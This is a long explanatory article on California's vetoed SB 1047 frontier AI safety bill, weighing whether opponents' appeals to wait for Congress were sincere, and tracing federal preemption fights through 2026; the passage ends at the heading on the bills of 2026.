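# Was "wait for federal legislation" a sincere stance on SB 1047 or a delaying tactic?

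## What was SB 1047, and who said it should wait for Congress?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. That summer, several opponents argued that rules for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, should come from the federal government and that states should hold back. The bill's supporters predicted that Congress would not act, and said the appeal to Congress served to block the only bill under consideration.

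The reply combines a forecast with an accusation, and the forecast could prove right even if every opponent meant what they wrote. OpenAI, the House Democrats, the business groups and the venture capital firms gave different reasons for opposing the bill, and some of them never asked for a federal law.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, that meant models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) was also covered if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds.

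The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model doing what would be a serious crime if a human did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. Before training a model, the bill required developers to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Developers had to describe in the protocol how they would test for critical harm and when they would shut the model down, then follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. They could not release a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report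 a safety incident to the state attorney general.

The shutdown duty covered training runs and copies of a model that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. A California State Assembly committee analysis stressed this limit because opponents often described the provision as a "kill switch" for open models. The bill barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who took safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing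 cluster for research.

Wiener wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that he published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the full bill in February 2024. The bill cleared a key Assembly committee on 15 August with amendments, some of them from Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer. According to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, the amendments removed a planned new agency and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the Assembly vote as 48 to 16 and the earlier Senate vote as 32 to 1 in *In Support of SB 1047*, while KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*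 reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 16. In his veto message, Newsom faulted the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find a state law preempted because it obstructs a federal law or enters a field that Congress has taken over entirely.

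The wording of a federal law determines how much room states keep to regulate. A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, as California does with the minimum wage. A federal ceiling bars states from demanding more. The Clean Air Act sets something close to a ceiling on emissions from new cars, though California can get special permission to set stricter rules. The difference matters a lot to the people who asked for federal action on AI, because a company that wants one rulebook for the whole country gains little from a floor that any state can build on. A ceiling gives the company its single rulebook, but if the federal standard is weak, residents of a stricter state lose protection. Congress can also bar state rules without setting any federal standard.

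In August 2024, there was no federal statute on frontier model safety to preempt SB 1047. The bill also included a provision that it would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi reminded the House Democrats on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, that passing it would not restrict Congress. The federal-first argument was therefore mostly about what California ought to do while Congress deliberated, rather than what it had the legal power to do.

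### OpenAI's letter

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made the fullest version of the argument in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, above all the aim that developers build and release frontier systems safely. But he argued that the implications for competitiveness and national security required that regulation of frontier models "be shaped and implemented at the federal level".

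Kwon's first argument was about expertise. SB 1047 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and it gave enforcement to the California attorney general and a new state board. Kwon thought these risks belonged with the federal bodies that already knew them: the National Security Council, the defense and intelligence agencies, the White House science office and the Commerce Department, which housed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the new US AI Safety Institute. This is a serious point about who can judge a bioweapons evaluation, although the bill did draw on federal knowledge, since it required developers to consider guidance from both NIST and the institute.

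Kwon then argued that few people in government understand these systems, and that if states competed with Washington to hire them, expertise would be thinner everywhere and policy more fragmented. Kwon gave no figures. The nine-member board would have needed few specialists, though the attorney general and the state agency writing the audit rules would have needed some too.

Kwon's letter devoted less space to the "patchwork", the opponents' word for many differing state laws that a company must obey at once, than its later fame might suggest. Kwon contrasted it with a "federally-driven set of AI policies" that would foster innovation and let the United States lead on global standards, and later asked for "clarity and certainty" for AI labs. The letter did not name any other state's law that would clash with SB 1047. Kwon also argued that a clear federal framework would help the United States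 keep its lead over China, and that the balance between open and closed models involves export controls and investment rules, which federal authorities are best placed to manage.

Kwon also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. This is partly an objection to regulation by a state, because a company can escape a state law more easily than a national one. His claim that the bill would slow innovation would apply equally to a federal law with the same duties.

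Kwon wrote that lawmakers in Congress had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" and named three that OpenAI had endorsed. The Future of AI Innovation Act would give congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute. The CREATE AI Act would widen access to computing and other resources for AI research. The National Science Foundation AI Education Act would support workforce training. As Kwon described them, none of the three would have put a binding safety duty on developers. They would have built up federal capacity, which fits the argument about expertise, but they would not have replaced SB 1047's protocol, its audits or the attorney general's power to sue.

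Kwon also pointed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and described it as containing voluntary commitments that OpenAI had joined. The National Venture Capital Association, a trade group for investors, noted in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that the order also required developers of certain powerful models to inform the federal government during training and disclose the results of their safety tests. However, a president can revoke an executive order.

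Kwon left the states to handle bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the building of data centers and power plants. The letter ended with a comparison to the telephone and the internet, which Kwon said the federal government primarily regulates. It set no deadline for Congress and did not discuss what states should do if Congress failed to act. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, said in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* that OpenAI's only real objection to it was that it was a state bill.

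### The House Democrats

The letters from California's members of Congress object both to the merits of SB 1047 and to legislating at the state level. An objection concerns the merits if it would still apply had Congress passed the same bill word for word. Otherwise, it concerns the level of government.

By that measure, Zoe Lofgren's first letter was almost entirely about the bill's merits. Lofgren, who represents San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August, posted by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she argued that the standards and tests the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped. She said the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. She expected developers to stop releasing open models (models that anyone can download and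 modify) if they could be liable for what strangers did with them, and she thought no entrepreneur would build on a model that its maker could switch off. She cited her committee's experience and asked the legislature to put the bill aside "for further study and consideration", but she did not ask California to leave the subject to Congress.

The objection about immature science is in tension with the argument that Congress should act first. If nobody yet knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities, Congress is no better placed than California's legislature to require the tests. Someone who holds both views therefore wants no law for now and a federal law later.

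Eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom on 15 August to urge a veto: Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They conceded that it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation. In the passages quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), they repeated the objections to the bill itself, arguing that methods for understanding AI risk were "still in their infancy", that developers could not control what users did with open models, and that the bill would endanger the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit".

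Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made who should legislate a prominent question in a letter to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the State Assembly. They acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill, and they supported its whistleblower protections, public reporting and CalCompute research, but they still found too little evidence for its core. They also argued that a California rule on open models could not stop someone in another state from releasing one on the internet, where Californians would find it. To protect against weapons of mass destruction, they said, the country should rely on federal controls over the physical tools needed to make them, which they had also proposed to Newsom on 15 August. They added that the federal government would have to negotiate any international rules, since AI crosses borders.

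Lofgren and Eshoo recalled that they had "acted vigorously" to protect California's privacy laws and its Clean Air Act exemptions from federal preemption. But they wrote that at times "the federal interest is substantial" and state legislatures should defer to "the federal legislative efforts", and they considered SB 1047 such a case.

Under this wording, states should defer to efforts, so a state would have to wait even if Congress had enacted nothing. Lofgren and Eshoo also did not specify which issues states should leave to the federal government. They defended California's right to regulate privacy and car emissions, even though privacy law affects internet companies nationwide and emissions rules reshape a national industry. Their remarks about China and international agreements suggest that they saw AI as closer to foreign policy. Lofgren was more explicit after the veto, when she called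 AI risk "an issue that should be handled at the federal level" and said that Congress and the administration were both working on it (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had not signed the letter of 15 August and issued her own statement within days. *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (Silicon Republic, 2024) reported that she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and referred readers to the many other AI proposals in the California legislature. "We must have legislation that is a model for the nation and the world," she wrote. She was calling for a better California law, though people often group her with those who wanted to wait for Congress. Some suspected an electoral motive, because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's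 seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

### Business groups and investors

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, wrote to Newsom on 22 August. Tom Quaadman, who signed the letter, accepted that government had a role in regulating AI but called the bill's requirements "premature" and said that they "would duplicate the federal efforts". These objections are hard to reconcile, because if the requirements duplicated federal ones, someone in Washington had already decided they were not premature. Quaadman named no federal bill or rule that SB 1047 would repeat. He described the patchwork of state laws mainly as a danger to small firms that use open models.

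The venture capital association was more specific. It called uniform national and global rules "crucial", especially on safety and security, and it could point to the duties in Biden's executive order and NIST's work on testing guidelines. It was appealing more to the executive branch than to Congress.

Two of the best-known investors in the SB 1047 debate hardly belong among those who wanted to wait for Congress. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, did not ask Congress to act in its 14-page letter to Wiener on 2 August. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, did argue that the bill would violate the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that burden trade between states far more than they benefit the state, even where Congress has not acted. But most of the letter would apply equally to a federal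 version of the bill. Ramaswamy argued that the thresholds would cover startups, that the terms were vague, and that existing criminal law already covered weapons and cyberattacks. He also objected to regulating developers at all before they released a product to consumers. Y Combinator, a startup investor, argued similarly in a June letter signed by more than 100 startups, placing responsibility for misuse "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them".

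### Three tests

Letters opposing a bill are weak evidence of motive, because someone who sincerely wants federal rules and someone trying to delay regulation could sign the same letter. Three tests help to tell them apart.

One test of sincerity is whether the speaker applies the same rule to other subjects. Lofgren and Eshoo volunteered their exceptions, which counts in their favor even though the rule is loose. In September 2018, after the Trump administration had moved to roll back federal net neutrality protections, Pelosi stood beside Wiener to support his state bill requiring internet providers to treat all traffic alike. In *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* she said that California's legislation would "lead the way in the rest of the country". She objected to the content of SB 1047 in 2024 and did not tell California to wait for Congress, so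 her two positions don't conflict. OpenAI's sincerity is harder to judge. Kwon separates federal from state subjects by whether they involve national security, but his division also roughly matches the company's own exposure, since rules on biased hiring fall largely on employers while rules on frontier models fall on OpenAI.

Another test is whether the speaker backs a federal bill with binding duties. Supporting "federal regulation" in general, or a bill that funds research, commits a company to nothing. OpenAI's three endorsements do not meet this test. However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government license advanced models, which Wiener pointed out was a heavier requirement than anything in SB 1047. For members of Congress, the best evidence is what they sponsor and vote for. Whether their bills pass is weaker evidence, because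 Lofgren and her colleagues were in the House minority and could not schedule a vote.

The last test is what the speaker does when Congress stalls. It is probably the most revealing, because by then waiting has a downside. A person who wants federal rules can press Congress harder, accept a state law as second best, or help states write matching laws. Continuing to oppose every state bill while doing little to advance a federal one would look more like delay, as would asking Congress to bar state laws without replacing them. This test can still mislead, since companies and politicians also change course when a new administration arrives.

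A stance that passes all three could still have harmed the cause of regulation, because a sincere position can also cause delay. Lofgren thought the evidence was too thin and openly asked for delay by requesting further study. Whatever each opponent's motives, the veto left frontier developers free of the duties in SB 1047.

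## Why did supporters call the appeal obstruction, and were they right on the evidence of 2024?

The supporters' argument had three premises: Congress would not pass binding rules for frontier models in time, the people appealing to Congress knew this, and SB 1047 would not get in Congress's way because a later federal law could override it. If all three were true, the appeal to Congress did nothing except block the state bill. Several supporters made parts of this argument in August 2024, and they differed over how much to blame the people making the appeal.

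### Who made the charge

The word "obstruct" comes from Gandhi's open letter to the House Democrats. He was surprised that members of Congress "mired in gridlock on federal AI regulation" would "attempt to obstruct state-level progress". His complaint was mostly about the effect of their own letter. He thought they were echoing industry talking points but left open whether they meant to, and he acknowledged the institutional hurdles they faced. If they considered state action inappropriate, he wrote, they should put their energy into a federal bill on the same risks.

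In his letter to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener praised her work on technology policy but observed that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". He answered OpenAI more sharply on 21 August, the day of Kwon's letter. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), he agreed that "ideally Congress would handle this" but doubted that it would. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports that he also replied that requiring companies to test their models thoroughly would strengthen national security.

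William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, accused the company of bad faith. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), sent to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature on 22 August, they wrote that OpenAI's complaints "are not constructive and don't seem in good faith". They argued that the federal bills OpenAI cited would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a foreseeably catastrophic product. The bills were therefore no substitute for SB 1047, they wrote, "and OpenAI knows as much".

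Mowshowitz conceded more to OpenAI, calling the preference for federal law "one of the best real criticisms" of the bill in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*. He wanted California to pass it anyway because he was "a realist about Congress" and expected no similar federal law soon, whoever won the presidency. He also proposed asking whether OpenAI would support an identical federal bill that gave the same responsibilities to the AI Safety Institute, NIST and the Justice Department. If it would not, he reasoned, its real objection lay elsewhere.

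### Did OpenAI criticize any provision?

Wiener said that OpenAI's letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill". This was true of the duties the bill placed on developers, but not of its provisions for enforcement. In the letter, Kwon named the safety and security protocols, enforcement by the attorney general and the Board of Frontier Models as provisions with national security implications, and he objected to giving such work to state bodies. He did not say that the tests were impossible, the audits intrusive or the penalties too high.

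According to Silicon Republic, Wiener also said OpenAI had acknowledged that the core provisions were "reasonable and implementable". But Kwon had expressed support only for some of the bill's aims.

Kwon's silence about the bill's duties could reflect either a sincere objection or a delaying tactic. Someone who thinks the wrong government is legislating has little reason to suggest edits. A company that wants no law at all would also avoid specifics, because the bill's author might accept its amendments and leave it without an excuse for opposing the bill. Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement, so OpenAI had a chance to ask for changes.

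OpenAI's support for AB 3211, a California bill to require labels on AI-generated images, audio and video, undercuts its complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but not its national security argument. A labeling rule in one state creates the same trouble for a national company as a safety rule in one state. The bill would have reached companies far beyond California, and Mowshowitz saw OpenAI's support for it as a contradiction, concluding that the company had "no particular issue with regulating AI at the state level". That conclusion goes too far, since Kwon's letter had expressly left deepfakes to the states.

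Kwon defended OpenAI's good faith in his letter. He wrote that the company had been "clear about our support for federal regulation" and pointed to the voluntary commitments that the White House had secured from it and other developers in July 2023. The former employees Saunders and Kokotajlo answered in a letter the next day that SB 1047 mostly asked for what developers had already promised. They wrote that its main addition was to make developers show the public that they were keeping their word and to hold them accountable if they were not.

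### Would Congress act in time?

The best evidence for the supporters' forecast came from Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, who had a large say in which bills reached a vote. After meeting Republicans on the House AI task force in June 2024, he said that Congress should not pass any new AI regulations, Punchbowl News reported in *Why Trump and Congress are such an odd fit*. Axios' *AI regulation hits a wall in the House* (2024) reported, citing a person in the room, that House Republicans would not support bills that would set up agencies, require licenses, fund research, "unleash" trial lawyers on developers or burden new developers. A federal copy of SB 1047, with its new board, its lawsuits by the attorney general and its duties on developers, would have faced several of these objections. Axios (2024) also reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had spoken in May against overly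 regulating AI companies.

Saunders and Kokotajlo cited the Scalise interview as proof that Congress had ruled out "meaningful AI regulation". But Scalise spoke only for House Republicans, and he told Punchbowl that he would look at "gaps in the laws". Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, told Fox News that he hoped to pass a short list of "easy, basic bills" that year. In the Senate, a spokesperson for Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, described the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, both of which OpenAI had endorsed, as "base hits". Kwon therefore had some grounds for saying that Congress was moving.

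However, those bills seemed able to pass because they put no duties on developers. Young told Axios that every bill with a chance of advancing in the Senate that year avoided new agencies and heavy licensing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were preparing a bill that included licensing, close to what Altman had recommended in 2023. House Republicans had already rejected the idea.

Lofgren and Eshoo offered the best evidence against the charge of obstruction. They had helped pass the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which led to NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and the science committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 with those risks as a major focus. They described Congress as proceeding "to formulate a regulatory scheme for AI". This record shows that Congress could legislate on AI research and voluntary standards, but it includes no binding safety duty on a developer.

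In August 2024, supporters of SB 1047 could expect little from Congress even if Democrats won back the House in November. A Democratic majority would probably have made Lofgren chair of the science committee, and she thought the evidence too thin for rules like the bill's.

Much of the disagreement over whether to wait for Congress was about how soon AI would become dangerous. Anthropic thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. Lofgren considered the catastrophes hypothetical, which meant Congress could take its time. But the evidence of 2024 clearly favored the supporters' doubts that Congress would pass binding rules within two or three years.

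### Did the opponents know?

OpenAI must have known that the three bills it endorsed could not replace SB 1047, given how Kwon himself described them. It is harder to establish whether the company also believed that Congress would never produce anything stronger. Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had worked there, cited no document or conversation about its lobbying.

They relied instead on the company's record. They wrote that OpenAI had made departing employees sign away the right to criticize it or lose vested equity worth millions of dollars, and that GPT-4 had been released early in India, against internal safety procedures. These are reasons to distrust the company in general, but its earlier warning about the European Union's AI Act is more relevant. They called Kwon's prediction that developers would leave California "contrived" because OpenAI had said the same about Europe and no exodus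 followed.

Even an opponent who expected nothing from Congress could have opposed SB 1047 sincerely. Lofgren thought the bill would harm open research and do little for safety, and a person with that view would prefer no law to this one. To show that OpenAI used Congress as a pretext, supporters also needed evidence that the company would resist the same duties in a federal bill. Mowshowitz proposed this test, but in August 2024 there was no such bill to apply it to.

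### Could Congress simply override California later?

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that if Congress ever acted, it "can preempt CA legislation". Gandhi made the same point to the House Democrats. The point was legally correct, but the history of data privacy suggests that it was politically weak.

California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, and in 2020 its voters created an agency to enforce it. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have overridden California's law. The two votes against came from Eshoo and Barragán, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022). Both signed the letter against SB 1047 two years later. Eshoo had proposed making the bill a minimum standard that states could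 exceed. Frank Pallone, the committee's Democratic chair and the bill's author, refused because he expected to lose the votes of Republicans who wanted it to override state laws.

Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected soon afterwards, saying, "It is imperative that California continues offering and enforcing the nation's strongest privacy rights." The newspaper called her statement a potential death knell for the bill, and the House never voted on it. In 2024 a Republican and a Democrat sponsored another bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, which would also have overridden California's law, but it failed too. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Agency Talks Specter of Federal Preemption*, Jennifer Urban, who chaired the state's privacy agency, responded to the 2024 bill by saying that 9.4 million Californians had voted for strong protections with a floor below which they could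 not be weakened.

The dispute has since spread to other states. In April 2026 the agency, now called CalPrivacy, wrote to Congress about a new federal privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act (CalPrivacy, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *California Among a Dozen States Opposing Federal Privacy Bill* counted 20 comprehensive state privacy laws that the bill would threaten.

Once a state law exists, it gains defenders, including the officials who enforce it, the people it protects and the state's members of Congress. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, reported by StateScoop, also supports this. Someone who sincerely wanted a single federal standard therefore had a good reason to stop SB 1047 before it became law. Kwon, Lofgren and Eshoo did not make this argument, although Eshoo's own fight in 2022 was excellent evidence for it.

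But supporters can also cite the privacy history in reply. The technology industry widely backed the 2022 bill, and skeptics told the Los Angeles Times that companies wanted it to block California's law before it took full effect. California also influenced the bill, which its backers revised to let the state's privacy agency enforce the federal rules. Companies that face no state rules have less reason to ask Congress for national ones. SB 1047 might therefore have made a federal law more likely, although developers would probably have pressed for one that barred stricter state rules.

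Wiener simplified the precedent when he said that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its privacy law and its residents would have "no protection whatsoever for their data". He exaggerated, because federal laws already covered health records and children's data. If California had had no law to defend, Congress might also have passed the 2022 bill, though Ashkan Soltani, who then ran the state's privacy agency, considered that bill weaker than California's law. Gandhi also listed privacy among Congress's failures, but he did not mention that three of the people he was writing to had fought the 2022 bill to protect California's law.

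### Was privacy different?

Eshoo's two positions look hard to reconcile. In 2022 she argued that "States need flexibility to respond to changes in technology", as quoted in Fox Rothschild's *Congresswoman says no to ADPPA citing preemption of California law* (2022). She answered industry's fear of a patchwork of state laws by saying that Congress had traditionally let states go further than federal law. In 2024 she and Lofgren told California to defer to Congress on a technology that was changing much faster.

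Lofgren and Eshoo's defense was that SB 1047, unlike privacy law, dealt with national security and foreign policy. This distinction is reasonable, and it is enough to show that they did not flatly contradict themselves. A privacy law protects Californians whatever other states do, while a rule on dangerous models protects them only if developers elsewhere also obey it. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this problem by covering any developer doing business in California, but it could not have bound one that stayed out of the state.

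It does not explain their whole position, however. They supported parts of the bill, including its whistleblower protections, so they accepted California legislating on some aspects of frontier AI. In 2022 Eshoo refused to give up a state law for a federal bill that had 53 votes in committee, yet in 2024 she asked California to give up a bill that had no federal counterpart. National security is a reason to prefer a federal law to a state law, but to show that no law was better than a state law, she and Lofgren had to rely on their objections to the bill itself.

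### Anthropic's answer to the same question

Anthropic shared some of the opponents' worries but sought to amend the bill. In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature adopted its amendments. It objected that the state could sue developers before any harm occurred, and that a new state agency with no firsthand experience of building frontier models would set standards. The second objection resembles Kwon's argument about expertise. But Anthropic's remedy was to drop the agency, let companies write their own safety protocols, and make them share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic did not discuss in the letter how slowly Congress might act, and the only debate it reserved for the federal level was over the use of AI by the military and intelligence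 agencies.

On 21 August, the same day that Kwon wrote to Wiener, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He accepted that in theory catastrophic risks "might be best handled at the federal level", but worried that in practice "Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time". He added that California could still draw on federal expertise by using the guidance that the AI Safety Institute was likely to publish.

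Anthropic, a frontier developer that would have had to obey SB 1047, granted much of Kwon's premise about national security and still leaned toward the bill. A company could therefore prefer federal rules without opposing SB 1047. The contrast does not prove that OpenAI was insincere, because Anthropic had won many of the changes it wanted (about half by its own reckoning, at least three-quarters by Mowshowitz's) and thought the danger was close. Unlike Anthropic, however, Kwon did not consider what California should do if Congress failed to act.

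### What Newsom said

Newsom vetoed the bill without adopting the federal-first argument. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. "A California-only approach may well be warranted - especially absent federal action by Congress," he wrote, as long as it was based on evidence and science. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

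Newsom's stated objections were to the content of the bill. He thought that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill put strict standards on even basic uses of a large model, and he wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading. These objections would apply equally to a federal copy of SB 1047. Newsom did cite the AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance on national security risks, but as an example of the evidence he wanted, alongside work by California's own agencies.

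Many supporters did not believe Newsom's stated objection that the bill spared small models. The blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill, argued that nobody on either side had wanted it rejected for that reason. It suggested that Newsom may have been responding to pressure from wealthy allies, above all the investor Ron Conway. If so, the veto message is a poor guide to his motives, but the blog also offered no evidence that the appeal to Congress had swayed him.

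In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of large corporations and again blamed Congress for its paralysis. In a statement posted by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren welcomed the veto and still argued for federal action first, although Newsom had just written that California might have to act alone.

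## What did Congress do after the veto?

As SB 1047's supporters had forecast, Congress passed no law that put safety duties on frontier developers between the veto in September 2024 and early December 2026. In 2025, Congress mainly fought over whether to suspend state AI laws without replacing them. Serious federal bills arrived only in 2026, and some would have given the federal government stronger powers than SB 1047 would have given California.

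### The federal efforts OpenAI cited

Kwon's letter relied on three bills, an executive order and a new testing institute. Even the most relevant bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have had the AI Safety Institute write only voluntary standards, according to the law firm Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024). The committee approved the bill just before the August recess, and Mintz already thought passage unlikely because so little of the session remained.

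GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, as a cosponsor, but the bill never got a vote in the full Senate. It reached the Senate calendar on 18 December and expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The CREATE AI Act and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act, which the same committee had approved, expired at the same time.

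President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting requirement for developers. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular but had not finalized it.

The institute survived. It had signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI later described it as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump." But it still lacked the statutory basis that OpenAI had endorsed in 2024. A House draft of June 2026 would have "formally" established it, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

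### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package. The House text barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws that treated AI like any other technology, and criminal laws. It created no federal safety rules. The House passed the package by 215 to 214 on 22 May.

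The Senate was using a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a budget bill but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal funding. His first version required states to comply to receive their share of a $42.45 billion broadband program. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz limited the condition to $500 million in new funding. Democrats argued that the wording still put money from the original program at risk.

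On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, among others. But a law qualified for an exemption only if it did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics said this condition could make the exemptions meaningless.

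Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. She said "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress passed its own protections for children and privacy. She accepted that federal law might one day override state law, but she wanted the federal law first. In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against. Trump signed the package without the moratorium on 4 July.

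Senators disliked preemption less than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed, and he kept seeking a federal override. But the vote shows that very few senators would go on record for suspending state laws when Congress had nothing to put in their place.

### The defense bill and the December order

Republican leaders tried again within five months. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that they were circulating new preemption language. Scalise wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly backed the idea and called for one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes. In early December, Scalise conceded that the language would not be in the defense bill.

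Trump then acted alone. On 11 December 2025 he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order against state AI laws. It directed:

- the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws;
- the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them;
- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state rules;
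- the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output;
- White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data centers and state purchasing.

An executive order cannot override state law by itself, as a federal statute or an agency rule authorized by statute can. The task force could only ask a court to strike down a law on existing legal grounds. The two commissions had to find their authority in statutes written long before frontier models existed, and the Commerce Department could attach only the conditions to grants that Congress had allowed. The administration acknowledged that lasting preemption needed Congress when it requested legislation.

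The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026, and the White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations in March. The order did not stop large states from legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law, within days of the order. Political pressure may have mattered more in Republican states. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

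The wider claim of a chilling effect is harder to support. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* describes a "cooling effect" on state legislatures and cites Utah, which weakened an earlier AI disclosure law. But Utah weakened that law in 2025 under pressure from technology companies, before Trump signed the order.

### The bills of 2026

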